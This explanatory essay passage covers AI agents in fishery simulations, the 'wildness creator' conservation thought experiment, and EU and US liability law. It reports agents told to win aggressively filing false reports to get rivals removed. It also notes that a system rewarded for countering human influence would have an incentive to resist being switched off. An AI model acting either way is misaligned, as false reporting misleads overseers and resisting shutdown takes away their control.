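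Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report each other for breaking rules, in a fishery and two other settings. Under the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent. When half the agents had instructions to win aggressively, the fishing runs ended within three rounds. The fish had not run out; false reports had removed most of the agents. A better system verified reports and gave each agent a reliability score:

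*score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))*

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that proved valid, *f* is the number that proved false, and *k* sets the severity. With *k* at 3, a new agent starts at two-thirds, then falls to one-third after one false report and one-sixth after two. On a scale where 1 means removing agents at random, this system scored 1.91 in the aggressive fishery, compared with 0.81 for the simplest system. Real operators face the same danger if a competitor can trigger an agent's withdrawal just by complaining.

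These games are useful for finding ways in which a group of agents can fail, but they are little help in estimating how often real fisheries would collapse. In GovSim, the fish double every month and the agents know the rule, whereas real managers know neither the stock nor its growth rate exactly. None of the models in the table is among the strongest of late 2026. Small changes to the set-up also affect the results a great deal. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, changed only how agents that could not communicate were told to reason, and the total gain in GovSim rose from 207 to 400. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, found that different simulation methods produced strikingly different behaviour among simulated farmers who irrigate and fish in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia.

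### A machine that keeps people out

*Designing Autonomy* (Cantrell, Martin and Ellis, 2017) asks whether a deep-learning system could look after a wild place without direct human intervention. The paper's "wildness creator", a thought experiment, would sense and alter its surroundings, learn its own strategies and counter every form of human influence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Yong describes how it might block artificial light, redirect water or send drones to cull invasive species. Cantrell told Yong that he did not want conservation to go in that direction.

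The idea responds to a real problem. Erle Ellis argues that people tend to over-curate nature, so even well-meant conservation makes a place conform to human preferences. A learning system might find methods nobody would have thought of. But people would still have built the machine and chosen what counts as human influence, so the result would probably be no wilder.

Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy* (2017) points out that the wildness creator lacks the clear destination and rules of the road that a driverless car has. For example, it is unclear whether the machine could cull a species that became very common. Protecting rare species and keeping common ones abundant are different goals, and choosing between them is a value judgement. The article credits this point to Victor Galaz and a co-author, whose reply, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), calls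 for openness about the algorithms. Wildlife might also evolve in response to the machine, and perhaps come to manipulate it.

Other critics object to leaving people out. The ecologist and philosopher Eric Higgs told Yong that conservation works only when people are invested in caring for a place, and that the concept denies this. Real Life's *decision trees* argues that such systems take decisions away from politicians and the people they represent. A system rewarded for countering all human influence would also have an incentive to resist staff trying to switch it off, so its designers would have to keep the switch outside its control.

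### Who is responsible

Chapman and colleagues asked in 2022 who would be to blame if a fish stock collapsed under an RL agent's quotas. Someone who sued the developer for negligence would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is already difficult in environmental cases and harder when nobody can explain the agent's policy. Good test records would make this easier, because a developer whose own tests showed the agent fishing the last survivors of a stock could hardly claim that the collapse was unforeseeable.

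In the European Union, the Environmental Liability Directive covers some of these cases, whether or not the operator uses AI. Since 2007, operators of listed activities, including storing water behind a dam under a permit, have been liable for serious environmental damage even if they were not at fault. For other activities, operators are liable for damage to protected species and habitats if they were at fault or negligent. Member states may excuse an operator who was not at fault and fully complied with a permit. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and property damage, but not harm to a wild river itself.

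The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in water supply, such as a system that monitors pressure. A program that only times releases for fish would probably fall outside this category. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can override and stop them and reviewers stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check the amended text for the date that applies.

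American federal law deals with the risk less directly. Under a 2018 act, water suppliers that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their systems, including automated controls, and review the assessment every five years. The Endangered Species Act prohibits people, companies and public agencies from killing listed animals without authorisation, with no exception for decisions left to a machine.
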